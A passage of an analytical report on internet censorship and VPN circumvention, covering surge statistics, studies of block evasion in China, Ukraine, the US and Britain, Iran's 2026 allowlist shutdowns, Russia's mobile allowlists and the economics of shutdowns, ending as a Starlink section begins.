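Proton VPN has a commercial interest in large numbers, and it does not give the sign-up counts behind its percentages. A rise of 35,000% multiplies the baseline by 351. If ten Afghans a day had been signing up, the new figure would be 3,510, a tiny number in a country of about 40 million people. If the baseline had been 1,000, it would be 351,000. Low baselines also produce the most dramatic headlines, because the same 5,000 extra sign-ups are a rise of 50,000% where ten people a day normally sign up, but 500% where a thousand do. Britain's 1,200% rise could easily have involved more people than Afghanistan's 35,000% rise.

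A shutdown can distort the baseline too. Suppose 1,000 people normally sign up each day, only one signs up on the last day of a blackout, and 4,001 sign up the next day, when access returns. That is a rise of about 300% over a normal day but 400,000% over the day before. Proton VPN's log doesn't give the dates of its January 2026 baseline for Iran. Access had by then been almost completely cut off for about two weeks, so an unusually low baseline may explain part of the enormous figure.

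The VPN review site Top10VPN measured a much smaller surge in Afghanistan, with demand 574% above the average of the previous 28 days, according to TechRadar's *VPN usage up 35,000% in Afghanistan as authorities restrict access* (2025). That is nearly a sevenfold increase, compared with 351-fold for Proton VPN. Both figures could be correct, because a peak is higher than an average and a free service probably attracts an unusual share of new users in a poor country. Either figure alone would be a misleading measure of how Afghans as a whole responded.

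Proton VPN's own publications are inconsistent in places. Its article gives a rise of 3,000% for Uganda after access returned, while its log gives 8,500% for what appears to be the same event. Its annual review counts six countries with a spike above 5,000% in 2025, but the article lists seven. These discrepancies are minor, and a later peak might explain the one for Uganda, but they are a reason to treat the figures as rough signs that something happened. The figures can't support a ranking of populations by how hard they resisted.

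### Surges that followed the return of service

A VPN needs a working connection, so a complete cut prevents new sign-ups as well as VPN use. During Iran's June 2025 shutdown, Proton VPN's traffic from the country stayed at a fraction of its usual level. The 5,500% rise came on 26 June, after a ceasefire and the return of ordinary, censored access. Psiphon did better during the shutdown because it could use the web traffic that was still allowed through.

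Events followed the same order in Afghanistan. The Taliban cut off the internet and telephones on 29 September 2025, for 48 hours according to TechRadar, and no VPN could help. The surge began a week later, when the authorities left people connected but restricted Facebook, Instagram and other platforms. The large rises in Tanzania and Uganda also came once service resumed. These figures are evidence that people wanted to reach blocked sites or prepare for the next cut, but not that VPNs had defeated the shutdowns.

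The Internet Society's *VPN Demand Surges by 5016% in Bangladesh* cites a count by the review site vpnMentor in which demand peaked on 25 July 2024, during a five-day shutdown. People with no connection can't look for a VPN online, so the rise must have come from people who were still online or had regained access.

Some surges precede a block or happen without one. Sign-ups in Iran rose by 1,000% on 7 January 2026, the day before the cut. They rose by 2,900% in Zambia on the eve of its August election, and by 490% in Guinea-Bissau after a rumour, which the government denied, that it would block TikTok. The American military strikes of 3 January triggered the surge in Venezuela. News alone can increase demand. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic led more people in China to get past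 the firewall.

Sign-ups also don't show what people wanted to reach. Spain's football league obtained a court order to block addresses used for pirated match streams, but many of these addresses belonged to Cloudflare, which shares them among millions of lawful sites. Proton VPN recorded rises of 110% in February 2025 and 200% in October, and noticed that they occurred whenever the blocks were in place, not just during matches. Many of the new users were probably trying to open ordinary websites that had been blocked along with the pirated streams.

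### From a search to regular use

Someone can search for a VPN without installing one, install one without creating an account, or use one once and never open it again. Companies and researchers measure different steps, and reports of a "surge in VPN use" often mix them up. For example, TechRadar describes Proton VPN's figure for Afghan sign-ups as usage.

Britain's Online Safety Act required sites with pornography to check visitors' ages from 25 July 2025, but British visitors could avoid the check by using a VPN server abroad to appear to be in another country. Proton VPN's sign-ups rose to 13 times their usual level. Total VPN downloads passed two million in August and were still close to 800,000 a month in April 2026, according to a Cybernews count reported in Compare the Cloud's *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month*.

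Daily use rose much less. The Independent (2025) reports estimates from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that about 650,000 people a day used VPN apps before 25 July, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and around 900,000 in November. Daily use therefore slightly more than doubled, and about a third of the increase remained three months later. Compare the Cloud takes the continuing downloads as a sign that some Britons now use VPNs routinely. The daily figures support this for perhaps 250,000 people. They also suggest that most people who downloaded an app in August did not become daily users, since there were two million downloads that month but only about 750,000 more daily users than before 25 July.

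The daily figures are estimates rather than direct counts of users. They come from the app-analytics company Apptopia, as Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* confirms. A spokesperson told ISPreview that Ofcom's supplier combines several data sources to train models that estimate usage. The same method produced the estimates before and after the law, so the rise and fall are more reliable than any single total.

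American search data show a similar decline from a smaller peak. Since 2023, 25 states have passed laws requiring age checks on pornography sites. Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, found that searches for "VPN" rose by 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed elevated for about 20 weeks. Ross, Vinals Musquera and Sanderson, in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, put the increase at 23.6% three months after the laws passed. But most people who have found a VPN that works have no reason to search again, so a fall in searches doesn't necessarily mean a fall in use.

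### China's Instagram block

On 29 September 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. Researchers had an unusually good chance to see who would make the effort to evade the block, because the service had been openly available the day before. They collected 419,279 posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there had to be using a VPN or a similar tool.

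The number of people in the sample who posted on an average day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who kept posting were a much larger share than the 3% to 15% of Chinese internet users whom earlier studies had found evading the firewall. Not all of them already had a VPN. The app VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China between 28 and 29 September.

Scaled up, the figures suggest that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram. That range depends on assumptions about how often people post and tag their location. Those who tag their location may also be keener on Instagram than the average user. The main result doesn't depend on the exact total.

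Once people had a VPN for Instagram, they could open everything else the firewall blocked. China had blocked Twitter since 2009, but new Twitter sign-ups there rose by more than 600% on the day of the Instagram block. Most of the newcomers had little interest in politics to begin with. Almost 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, and only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong's politics. Within a day or so, they were discussing it about as much as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including views of pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

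The researchers called this a gateway effect, in which a block on something popular and harmless leads people to tools that also open forbidden material. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, where an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Instagram itself lost users, while the audience grew for sites that China had blocked years earlier.

A trace of the effect remained in July 2017, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. Among Chinese-language Twitter users who had joined in the week after the block, the number who discussed his death was about three times what the normal rate of new accounts would predict. About six times the normal number had joined that week, so each was roughly half as likely as a typical new user to discuss it. The block still enlarged the political audience, because so many people had joined for other reasons.

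### Free access for Beijing students

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether the lack of a VPN is the main thing keeping Chinese people from foreign news. In a study of 1,800 university students in Beijing, they gave a randomly chosen group free tools to get past the firewall for 18 months and left the others with ordinary censored access. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with tools to visit Western news sites. The tools let the researchers see which foreign sites the students visited.

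Nearly half the students never used the tools. Of those who did, almost none outside the encouraged group spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Cost can't explain this, since the tools were free. On the open market, where prices ran from nothing to $25 a month, only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought such a tool.

The encouraged students, by contrast, kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended. They also knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and were gloomier about the economy. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Because a few months of prompting had a lasting effect, Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much they would value the news, and that fear of punishment probably hadn't held them back. Yang told the American Economic Association (2019) that people who want to counter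 censorship "need to tell people where to look."

Knowledge also spread slowly. If one student read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question on it correctly. In Chen and Yang's model, news spreading at this rate would not reach most students even if many more had free access, but it would eventually reach all of them if every student received both access and encouragement.

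This looks like the opposite of what happened with Instagram because most of the students had grown up without *The New York Times* and had no habit to protect, while Instagram's users missed something they had used the day before. A block that has been in place for years therefore needs less enforcement than a new one, because fewer people remember what they are missing. University students in Beijing are young and well educated, so the rest of the population would probably have used the tools even less.

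### Ukraine's ban on VKontakte

In May 2017 Ukraine ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook and one of the most popular in Ukraine. The government wanted to limit Russian propaganda and surveillance during the war with Russian-backed separatists. Golovchenko's *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* found that activity on the network fell even though the vast majority of users had the legal right and the technical ability to get round the block with a VPN.

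The ban did not apply in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, so Golovchenko compared VKontakte users there with users who lived within 50 kilometres of the Crimean border on the Ukrainian side. He counted the posts each person put on their own page. Activity in the two areas had followed similar trends before the ban, which made Crimea a reasonable guide to what would have happened without it. In his summary for The Journal of Politics blog (2021), he reports that at least 90% of the users in the blocked area were still logging on at least a month later, but that their daily activity had fallen greatly.

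The ban therefore achieved much of its purpose even though it almost completely failed to block access. Golovchenko attributes this to the few extra seconds that a VPN adds to each visit. Someone who used to open VKontakte many times a day, often out of boredom, had to decide each time whether it was worth the delay. The fall was as large among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones, which is hard to explain if the main cause was patriotism or obedience.

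The Chinese researchers counted only people who posted on Instagram. Given Ukraine's result, some of the 47% who disappeared from the sample may have kept a VPN and looked at Instagram now and then without posting. In both countries, far more people may have been able to reach the service than were still active on it.

VKontakte's audience kept shrinking in the longer run. In 2018, Ukrainian analysts working for NATO StratCom, a centre that studies propaganda and disinformation, examined more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles. According to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019), the number of active users had fallen threefold, and those who remained were more closely connected to one another, more radical and more hostile to Ukraine. This could have happened without the ban radicalising anyone, because the average user becomes more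 extreme if casual users leave and committed ones stay. But a smaller network in which most members agree may also push them towards more extreme views, and the analysis as reported doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Age checks in the United States and Britain

The most detailed recent evidence on VPN use comes from pornography sites. Pornhub, the largest, responded to most of the American state age-verification laws by blocking everyone who appeared to be in the state, including adults. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Residents could therefore use a VPN to reach Pornhub or visit a competitor without one.

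In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (2026), Brown, Davis and Pope followed the browsing of a changing panel of about 550,000 Americans between 2022 and 2024. They compared people in states where the restrictions had begun with people elsewhere. The company that collected the data knew where each device was registered, so a VPN couldn't disguise the device's location. If a device from a blocked state spent time on Pornhub, its owner had almost certainly got round the geoblock.

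Of every 100 hours that people spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on sites that never complied, so the laws did not interrupt them. Of the other 50 or so, 30 continued on the same sites through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that had not complied, and people stopped visiting adult sites for the other 10. These effects stayed stable for several weeks.

That is a much higher rate of evasion than the theory of small obstacles would predict, particularly since free substitutes were easy to reach. The rate may be high partly because it is measured in hours, which gives more weight to heavy users, who have the most reason to install a VPN. The panel consists of adults who agreed to have their browsing tracked, and 87% of the devices are desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. The data also omit private browsing windows. Brown and colleagues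 think this does not bias their comparison, because private browsing doesn't get round a geoblock, but the omission means the result may not hold for everyone. Another difference from Ukraine is that a video site is just as useful when other people leave it, whereas a social network loses some of its value with every friend who stops posting.

British adults had an easier legal route, which was to prove their age. Between July and December 2025, 32 services recorded over 69 million completed checks, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Even so, estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Visits to sites without checks held steady on average, but ten of the 17 that Ofcom examined gained visitors. One of them went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000.

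The one-third fall in Britain probably overstates the decline in viewing. Ofcom's data leave out people who switched on a VPN before opening a site. They also count someone who visits five sites in a day as five visitors, so if that person then verifies their age on only one, the data show four lost visitors. But 47% of adults surveyed by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, said they had cut down since the checks began, so viewing probably did fall, though it is unclear by how much.

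People's willingness to get past an obstacle depends heavily on what they must do or disclose. In a web experiment with 1,635 adults who wanted to open restricted material, 99% ticked a box to state their age, 86% accepted an age estimate based on their email address and 51% agreed to a facial scan. Only 23% to 27% would provide government identification, and reassurances about how the site would handle their data made no difference.

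The children the British law was meant to stop have mostly used simpler methods than VPNs. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the British government in May 2026. Of these, 26% had ever used a VPN, but many did so for privacy or to watch videos from other countries, and 7% of all the children surveyed used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. The survey also found that 39% had got past some kind of age check, most commonly by pretending to be older, often with a false date of birth, and 10% had changed their apparent location.

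A much lower share of children, 5%, said they had bypassed an age gate in an Ofcom survey, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. The difference is too large to be chance. Much of it is very probably because BMG Research counted tick boxes and date-of-birth forms as checks. The wording of the questions may also affect how children answer.

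### When people persist and when they stop

These studies don't support a single rate at which people get round blocks. They do suggest which circumstances raise or lower it.

Habit seems to matter most in whether people get around a block. The Chinese Instagram users who kept using the app after it was blocked had received more likes and comments beforehand than those who stopped, so they had more to lose. The Beijing students had no such attachment to foreign news and ignored it even when access was free. Blocking a service people use every day will therefore produce more VPN users than blocking one they have barely tried, regardless of the political importance of either.

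Sudden blocks also produce more evasion than gradual ones. Someone who loses a service in the middle of a conversation has an immediate reason to install a VPN, whereas someone whose connection slowly gets worse may drift to another service. China slowed Google for years after a dispute in 2010 and blocked it outright only in 2014, by which time many users had presumably moved to Chinese search engines. Governments facing a protest seldom have time to slow a service gradually. Nepal blocked 26 platforms at once, and Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023 was similarly abrupt.

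A good substitute usually reduces evasion. Golovchenko lists three conditions for a ban to work: a similar alternative that remains available, a real delay in reaching the banned site, and a service that is already well known. Ukrainians could move to Facebook, but Chinese users had no close equivalent to Instagram. The American evidence fits this pattern less well, since most of the affected viewing continued on the same sites through VPNs even though competing sites were still accessible. Perhaps people stay with a familiar site when the workaround is easy enough. Substitutes can also defeat the purpose of a block, because people who move to a site that ignores the law still watch what the law was meant to restrict.

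Whether people evade a block depends on the time and risk involved as well as the money. The Ukrainian delay was only a few seconds, but people faced it at every visit, while a VPN that stays on in the background takes almost no effort after the first day. Penalties can deter people much more, as Brazil's Supreme Court tried to do by threatening VPN users with fines during its 2024 block of X. People who used VPNs to open blocked sites in China in 2014 and in the American states had little reason to expect punishment, so the high rates of evasion found there may not carry over to countries where using a VPN can lead to arrest.

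A block can end most use of a service even when workarounds are legal, cheap and widely known, as VKontakte's decline shows, though most of the American geoblocks failed to do so. In every case here, blocks did poorly at stopping determined groups. The people who kept using VKontakte were the ones Ukraine had most reason to worry about, and the heaviest Instagram users were the most likely to get through.

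When a government blocks another service, it gives more people a reason to use a VPN, which also lets them reach everything blocked earlier. China may have recognised this after it blocked Instagram. VPN users there began to report more trouble connecting in November 2014, and in January 2015 VPN companies complained of disruption as Beijing reportedly upgraded the firewall. Nobody outside the government can confirm that the influx of new users was the reason, but making VPNs harder to use was the obvious way to contain it.

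## Shutdowns that let only approved traffic through

China and Russia have to pick VPNs out from other traffic before they can block them. An allowlist removes that need, because a VPN app has to reach a server abroad, and if that server isn't on the list, the connection fails however well the app disguises it.

How much traffic gets through depends on what is on the approved list. Iran's list of June 2025 approved types of traffic rather than destinations, so Psiphon could keep working through foreign servers that looked like ordinary websites. A list of approved destinations would block those servers. People then have to route their traffic through an approved service, use an approved user's connection, or bypass the national network by satellite or phone-to-phone messaging.

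A government that wants to let some traffic through during a shutdown has to keep the country's addresses in the global routing tables, so that equipment at the gateway can deliver some people's packets and discard others'. If Iran had withdrawn its main routes in January 2026, the whole country would have become unreachable, as Egypt was in 2011, according to *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026) by Madory, an analyst at Kentik, which measures internet traffic.

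### Iran's shutdown of January 2026

Protests over the economy began in Iran on 28 December 2025, and local internet disruptions followed the next day. In Tehran they centred on the Grand Bazaar, the Baharestan district and the streets around universities, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026). Filterwatch, Miaan Group's internet monitoring project, collected similar reports from Shiraz, Isfahan, Mashhad and other cities. Phones appeared connected, but apps didn't load. VPN apps showed "connected" while almost no data passed through them.

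These cuts were too small to register in Kentik's national totals, but Aceto and colleagues found traces of them in Cloudflare's data. Web traffic that Cloudflare attributed to humans fell to about 35% of its peak on 4 January, and the share from automated programs rose. Programs keep retrying a page that won't load after people have given up. A public holiday on 2 January may explain part of the fall.

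On 8 January the Supreme National Security Council ordered the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, which runs the main gateway, to cut off the whole country. Shortly after 3 p.m. the company began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer kind of internet address. Filterwatch thinks the aim was to push traffic onto older IPv4 addresses, which Iran's filters handle better. Few people would have noticed, since IPv6 carried less than 1% of the data entering Iran by Kentik's count. IPv4 traffic began to fall sharply at about 8 p.m. and had almost stopped by 10:15.

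Even then, about 98% of Iran's IPv4 address space was visible in the routing tables, according to the IODA data that Aceto and colleagues use, but only about 3% responded to IODA's test messages. This gap is the main evidence that equipment at the edge of the network was discarding traffic. The 3% may have belonged to government bodies and other approved users, or may have been an artefact of the measurement. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka give a lower figure for visible routes, 80% to 88%, because they count every address block allocated to Iran, including the many that Iranian networks don't announce even in normal times.

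Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also counted the Iranian machines that internet-wide scans could detect. Between 7 and 16 January, the number fell by 98.7% at state telecoms companies, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. The falls were similar even though the companies are run separately, which suggests a single control point. In 2019, operators disconnected one after another.

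The authorities went further than in any earlier shutdown by also cutting the domestic network, text messages and many phone calls. Filterwatch reports that they switched off the SIM cards that give officials unrestricted access. Some people with special access must have stayed online, because state-aligned news agencies such as Fars and Tasnim posted on Telegram and X without interruption. Universities regained access for a few hours on 9 January. From 13 January, Madory saw traffic to the gateway company's own network rise and fall with the time of day, probably because approved users were connecting through it.

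Service came back in stages, starting with text messages on 15 and 16 January. Newsrooms and selected businesses regained foreign access from 16 January, and the domestic network returned on 17 January. On 18 January Google's web and image searches started working, while Gmail and Google Meet remained blocked or unreliable. By then the approved categories also included government sites, banks, shops, entertainment and some health and education services, according to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026). Broader access returned late on 26 January, after two days in which connections dropped and returned several times a day.

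Researchers disagree about how long this shutdown lasted because they differ over what counts as restoration. A working Google search, for example, did little to help someone reach a relative abroad. Aceto and colleagues say the shutdown lasted about ten days, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka end it on 25 January, and IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* puts it at nearly 20 days.

Aceto and colleagues conclude that no circumvention tool that relied on an ordinary internet connection could work during the cut, and that an allowlist blocks virtually all such tools. They inferred this from how the cut worked and from user reports, since nobody could run the usual censorship tests from inside the country. Filterwatch heard of minor successes with a few proxies, which suggests that the allowlist had small gaps.

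### Partial access in February

When broader access returned, traffic was about 25% of its level before the shutdown. It rose to 58.9% by 12 February, according to Filterwatch. Use of Gmail, Google Maps and Firefox came close to normal, but YouTube use did not really recover, which probably explains part of the remaining gap.

Google, Bing, Outlook, the Apple and Google app stores, GitHub, PlayStation and ChatGPT were among the foreign services that worked without a circumvention tool. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X did not work without one. WhatsApp had generally worked before January, but OONI's tests now showed a complete block. As ChatGPT's availability shows, a government can leave a foreign AI service open while restricting most social media. Under a strict allowlist, a government could also block a new AI service by never approving it.

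Aceto and colleagues describe this period as an allowlist, as did NetBlocks, a British organisation that tracks disruptions, at the time. They acknowledge that NetBlocks published no explicit evidence for the label. It is doubtful because the circumvention tool Psiphon reached more than four million daily users during the partial restoration, according to Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026). Psiphon could hardly have done so if the gateway had dropped all unapproved traffic. OONI's tests still found Psiphon blocked, but it may have got through on other networks or by other kinds of connection. Iran therefore probably had a mixture of approved services and heavy filtering in February, with enough openings for VPNs to work.

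### The second shutdown, from February to May

American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began on 28 February, and within hours the government cut off the internet again. Cloudflare recorded a 98% drop in web traffic at around 07:00 UTC, and a day later connectivity was at about 1% of normal. The routes stayed up again, but this time the system for making exceptions was already in place. Noticeably more approved traffic got through in the first ten days than in the same period of January's cut. Madory's *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) reports that by mid-April the volume was orders of magnitude greater than in January, though still a tiny fraction of normal.

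Kentik's figures are better evidence that approved access grew than the number of Iranian machines visible to internet-wide scans, because Kentik measures data actually delivered to Iran. The scan count rose from about 11,000 on 6 April to 73,000 on 19 May, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced nearly all of the rise to the same forged replies that inflated the count after each shutdown.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also recorded the end of the shutdown. From servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York, they tested one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks about twice a day. For weeks, only about 2% were reachable. On 26 May this jumped to about 10.5% within roughly 18 hours, and about 430 blocks changed in the results from all five cities. The percentages understate how much of the country reconnected, because many of the test addresses probably had no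 machine behind them. The sudden, simultaneous change is strong evidence of one central decision.

Two days later, NetBlocks put Iran's connectivity at 86% of its earlier level and Kentik put traffic at about 40%, according to the Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Both figures can be right because NetBlocks measures whether devices can connect, while Kentik measures how much data they receive. Most people were back online, but connections were often slow, and popular video and social media apps remained heavily restricted.

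### Who got permission to connect

By the spring of 2026, Iranians' access to foreign sites depended largely on status. Senior officials, state media figures and government allies had "white" SIM cards with unfiltered access. In early March, a government spokesperson said the state was giving access to people who could "carry the voice of the government further".

Businesses had to apply for access. In a pilot scheme that began in January at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to "misuse" their access. A fixed address makes it easy to trace activity to the applicant and cut them off. Some businesses could connect only from a particular place and for a limited time, according to *The price of access*.

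Later, mobile operators sold a service called Internet Pro to companies, researchers and other selected customers. The National Security Council approved it with a daily limit on foreign data, according to the German broadcaster DW. Many subscribers still needed a VPN for Instagram, X and YouTube, because the service exempted them from the shutdown but not from the older blocks on those sites. VPNs worked for these subscribers because the service let them reach foreign servers.

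The government has never published a list of approved users, and nobody outside it knows how many there were, according to Modern Ghana's *Inside Iran’s new two-tier internet access, as blackout drags on*. The scheme also undermined the official explanation that the shutdown protected the country from cyberattacks. A sociologist at Tehran University called the restrictions "discriminatory and humiliating", partly because the military officials and diplomats who kept full access were the most likely targets of such attacks.

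### How approved access leaked

People with approved connections can share them with people who lack approval. Madory reports that Iranians did this and that the government cracked down on them. Residual traffic dropped sharply on 2, 5 and 15 March, and the last drop reportedly coincided with action against approved users and organisations, though bombing may have contributed to any of the three. On 12 March many customers of a major fixed-line operator got their service back for 40 minutes, apparently because a routing fault had removed the block.

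People also sold access. Residents of Tehran at times paid about $7.50 per gigabyte during the shutdown, according to the Associated Press. That was roughly a hundred times the price afterwards, when 30 gigabytes cost about $2.25. At the shutdown price, a household might afford a few messages to relatives abroad but not video, while an organised group with money could stay in regular contact with the outside world.

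In March the remaining traffic, both leaked and authorised, came to less than 1% of the normal volume. The share of people online could have been much larger, but it can't have been most of the country. The government can also limit sharing by capping each approved user's data and punishing anyone whose line is unusually busy. But each newly approved user gains access that they can share or sell. An allowlist has to grow for the economy to function, and it becomes harder to enforce as it does.

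### Russia's mobile allowlists

Russia uses allowlists on a smaller scale. In 2025 the authorities began cutting mobile internet region by region, usually citing Ukrainian drone attacks, and that September the digital ministry introduced a list of services that would keep working during the cuts. By November 2026 the list had more than 900 services, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). They include Yandex, the shopping sites Ozon and Avito, the government services portal and the national instant-payment system. The ministry chooses services that are popular in Russia or that federal or regional authorities propose, and the security agencies have to agree.

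Russia's allowlists apply to mobile connections, so people can still use fixed broadband, with its ordinary filters, whereas Iran cut both. Russia's list consists of domestic services, while Iran's February list included big American companies. A Russian on a restricted mobile connection can shop, pay and book a doctor's appointment but can't reach a VPN server abroad. Someone who needs a VPN can often wait until they get home.

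When sites share an address, blocking it also blocks unrelated sites, and approving it lets unapproved sites through. In August 2026 Russia's digital ministry told hosting companies and content delivery networks to move allowlisted sites to separate ranges of addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). The ministry wanted to stop VPNs and banned sites from using the approved ranges, and the FSB, the domestic security service, had endorsed the plan. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that the ministry also began to act against approved sites that carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs.

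The list has more than 900 services but leaves out most of what people use a phone for. CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) reports that mobile traffic fell across Russia in the first half of 2026, by as much as 40% in some regions, and attributes the fall to constant blocking. Some of this traffic presumably moved to home and office Wi-Fi. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said on 12 November that the list had almost reached the limit of what mobile operators could technically support. If so, Russia can't make the shutdowns much less disruptive by approving more sites.

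Iran may have learned from Russia. Global Voices' *Iran’s digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) cites an analysis in *Foreign Policy* that found significant Russian influence on Iran's January shutdown. The two countries' systems are similar in principle, but Iran already had a domestic network and had long exempted certain SIM cards from censorship, so it could have developed much of its allowlist without Russian help.

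### What the shutdowns cost Iran

Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said the January shutdown cost about $35.7 million a day, with online sales down by as much as 80%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran's forced nationwide internet blackout becomes second-longest on record* (2026). Filterwatch cites reports that it cost 5 trillion tomans a day. The two figures match at an exchange rate of 140,000 tomans to the dollar, so they are probably the same estimate in different currencies. For the second shutdown, Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated direct losses of $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect losses of about twice that.

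The reports of these estimates do not describe either man's method, so it is unclear which losses they counted. A reliable estimate would have to separate lost sales from postponed ones. For the second shutdown, it would also have to exclude the effects of air strikes, inflation and an American blockade of Iranian ports. Kolahi's direct figure is close to the minister's and may be based on it, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

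Kolahi's estimate of direct losses comes to roughly $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion over the 87 days from 28 February to 26 May, or $7.8 billion to $10.4 billion with indirect losses. These totals assume that every day cost the same. The daily cost could have fallen as firms closed or found other ways to trade, or risen as they ran out of savings.

The losses were also uneven. Hashemi said about 10 million Iranians had jobs that depended on the internet. A gamer in Isfahan told the Associated Press that the shutdown had lost him much of the audience he had spent years building on YouTube and Instagram. He said many other content creators had lost all their income, changed jobs or sold their equipment to get by. A daily total can't show this damage, which continues after the connection comes back.

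### How long a government can keep this up

In January many observers expected the cost to limit the shutdown. Prakash (2026), in *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, argued that the government would eventually have little choice but to restore limited service. Some evidence suggests that economic pressure mattered. A government spokeswoman had indicated that foreign services would not return before the Persian new year on 20 March, yet many were back by the end of January. But the government had also crushed the protests by then, so it had less reason to keep the country offline.

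The second shutdown showed that a government could withstand the economic damage for much longer than it had seemed. Iran was already at war and its economy was in severe trouble, yet its government kept about 90 million people cut off for nearly three months. Libya kept up a shutdown for almost six months in 2011, but it had a fifteenth of Iran's population, and far less business depended on the internet then.

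Iran restored access on 26 May, as negotiators appeared to be nearing a more permanent truce. The prospect of a truce was probably the immediate reason, since economic losses and public criticism had been building for weeks without ending the shutdown. The sudden restoration also fits a political decision better than a gradual retreat under economic pressure. Economic losses may still have made the government more willing to act as soon as the talks progressed.

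Madory suggests that approved access can prolong a shutdown by relieving the pressure to end it. Companies that get their own access back have less reason to lobby for everyone else's, and those that matter to the economy or have ties to the government are more likely to get it. Most of the remaining harm falls on shopkeepers, freelancers and families, who have less influence. An allowlist may therefore reduce the political pressure on a government more than it reduces the economic damage to the country.

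In an opinion article on 14 April, Hashemi set out a plan for Iran's internet that Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) interprets as a proposal to end public access to the global internet permanently and reserve it for selected users. That had not happened by December 2026, but the connection that returned in May was worse than before. In June, Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection 2* (2026) reported long delays, unstable connections and widespread false DNS answers, and found that people with privileged access accounted for much of the recovery in traffic. Users told Habibinia, in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026), that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN.

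The restrictions continued into the winter. Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* reports that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political and online freedom, cut Iran's internet score from 13 to 9 out of 100 in 2026, among the worst in the world alongside China and Myanmar. On 1 December Novak (2026), in *Iran’s Internet*, described rising prices, restricted connections and a lucrative market in VPNs. The site that published the article is openly anti-government, but the complaints match those from June.

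A bill before Iran's parliament would require online services to verify their users' identities, according to *Iran's internet bill targets anonymity by tying accounts to real identities* (Abedi, 2026). During the shutdowns, merchants had to identify themselves to get a foreign connection. If the bill passes, anyone in Iran who wants an account on a complying service will have to do the same, even when the internet is working normally.

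## Satellite internet: Starlink in Iran and elsewhere

Iran's allowlists worked because almost all traffic had to cross the national gateway. A satellite terminal, the dish and electronics that connect a user to a satellite internet service, doesn't use that gateway. Most of the evidence on satellite links during shutdowns concerns Starlink, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Starlink had no real rival in early 2026. OneWeb, with about 650 satellites, had a fraction of Starlink's capacity and terminals that were harder to set up, and Amazon had only recently begun launching its network, according to *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People* (Pultarova and Kim, 2026).

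### From a rooftop to a ground station abroad

A Starlink terminal consists of a Wi-Fi router and a flat antenna about the size of a computer monitor. A phone joins the Wi-Fi as it would at home. The antenna transmits the phone's data to a satellite about 550 kilometres up, which relays it to a ground station with a cable connection to the internet. If the satellite has no ground station in view, it can pass the data to other satellites by laser until the data reaches one that does. Replies come back the same way.

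A Starlink terminal in Iran connects to the internet through a ground station in another country. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced both of the 2026 shutdowns to the state gateway company, whose equipment discarded packets crossing the border. Starlink data never passes through that equipment. "There's no wire for the government to cut," the satellite expert Jonathan McDowell told the American broadcaster NPR, in Michigan Public's *There's an internet blackout in Iran* (2026). Starlink also bypasses Iran's everyday filters, so users can open Instagram or YouTube without a VPN.

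Satellites in such a low orbit cross the sky in minutes, so the terminal has to keep switching from one to the next. It needs its own position and the exact time to work out which satellite to use and stay synchronised with it. It normally gets both from the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation system. SpaceX can also use each terminal's location to apply different rules in different places, for example by refusing service in one country or limiting how fast a terminal can move in another.

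### How many Iranians could use it

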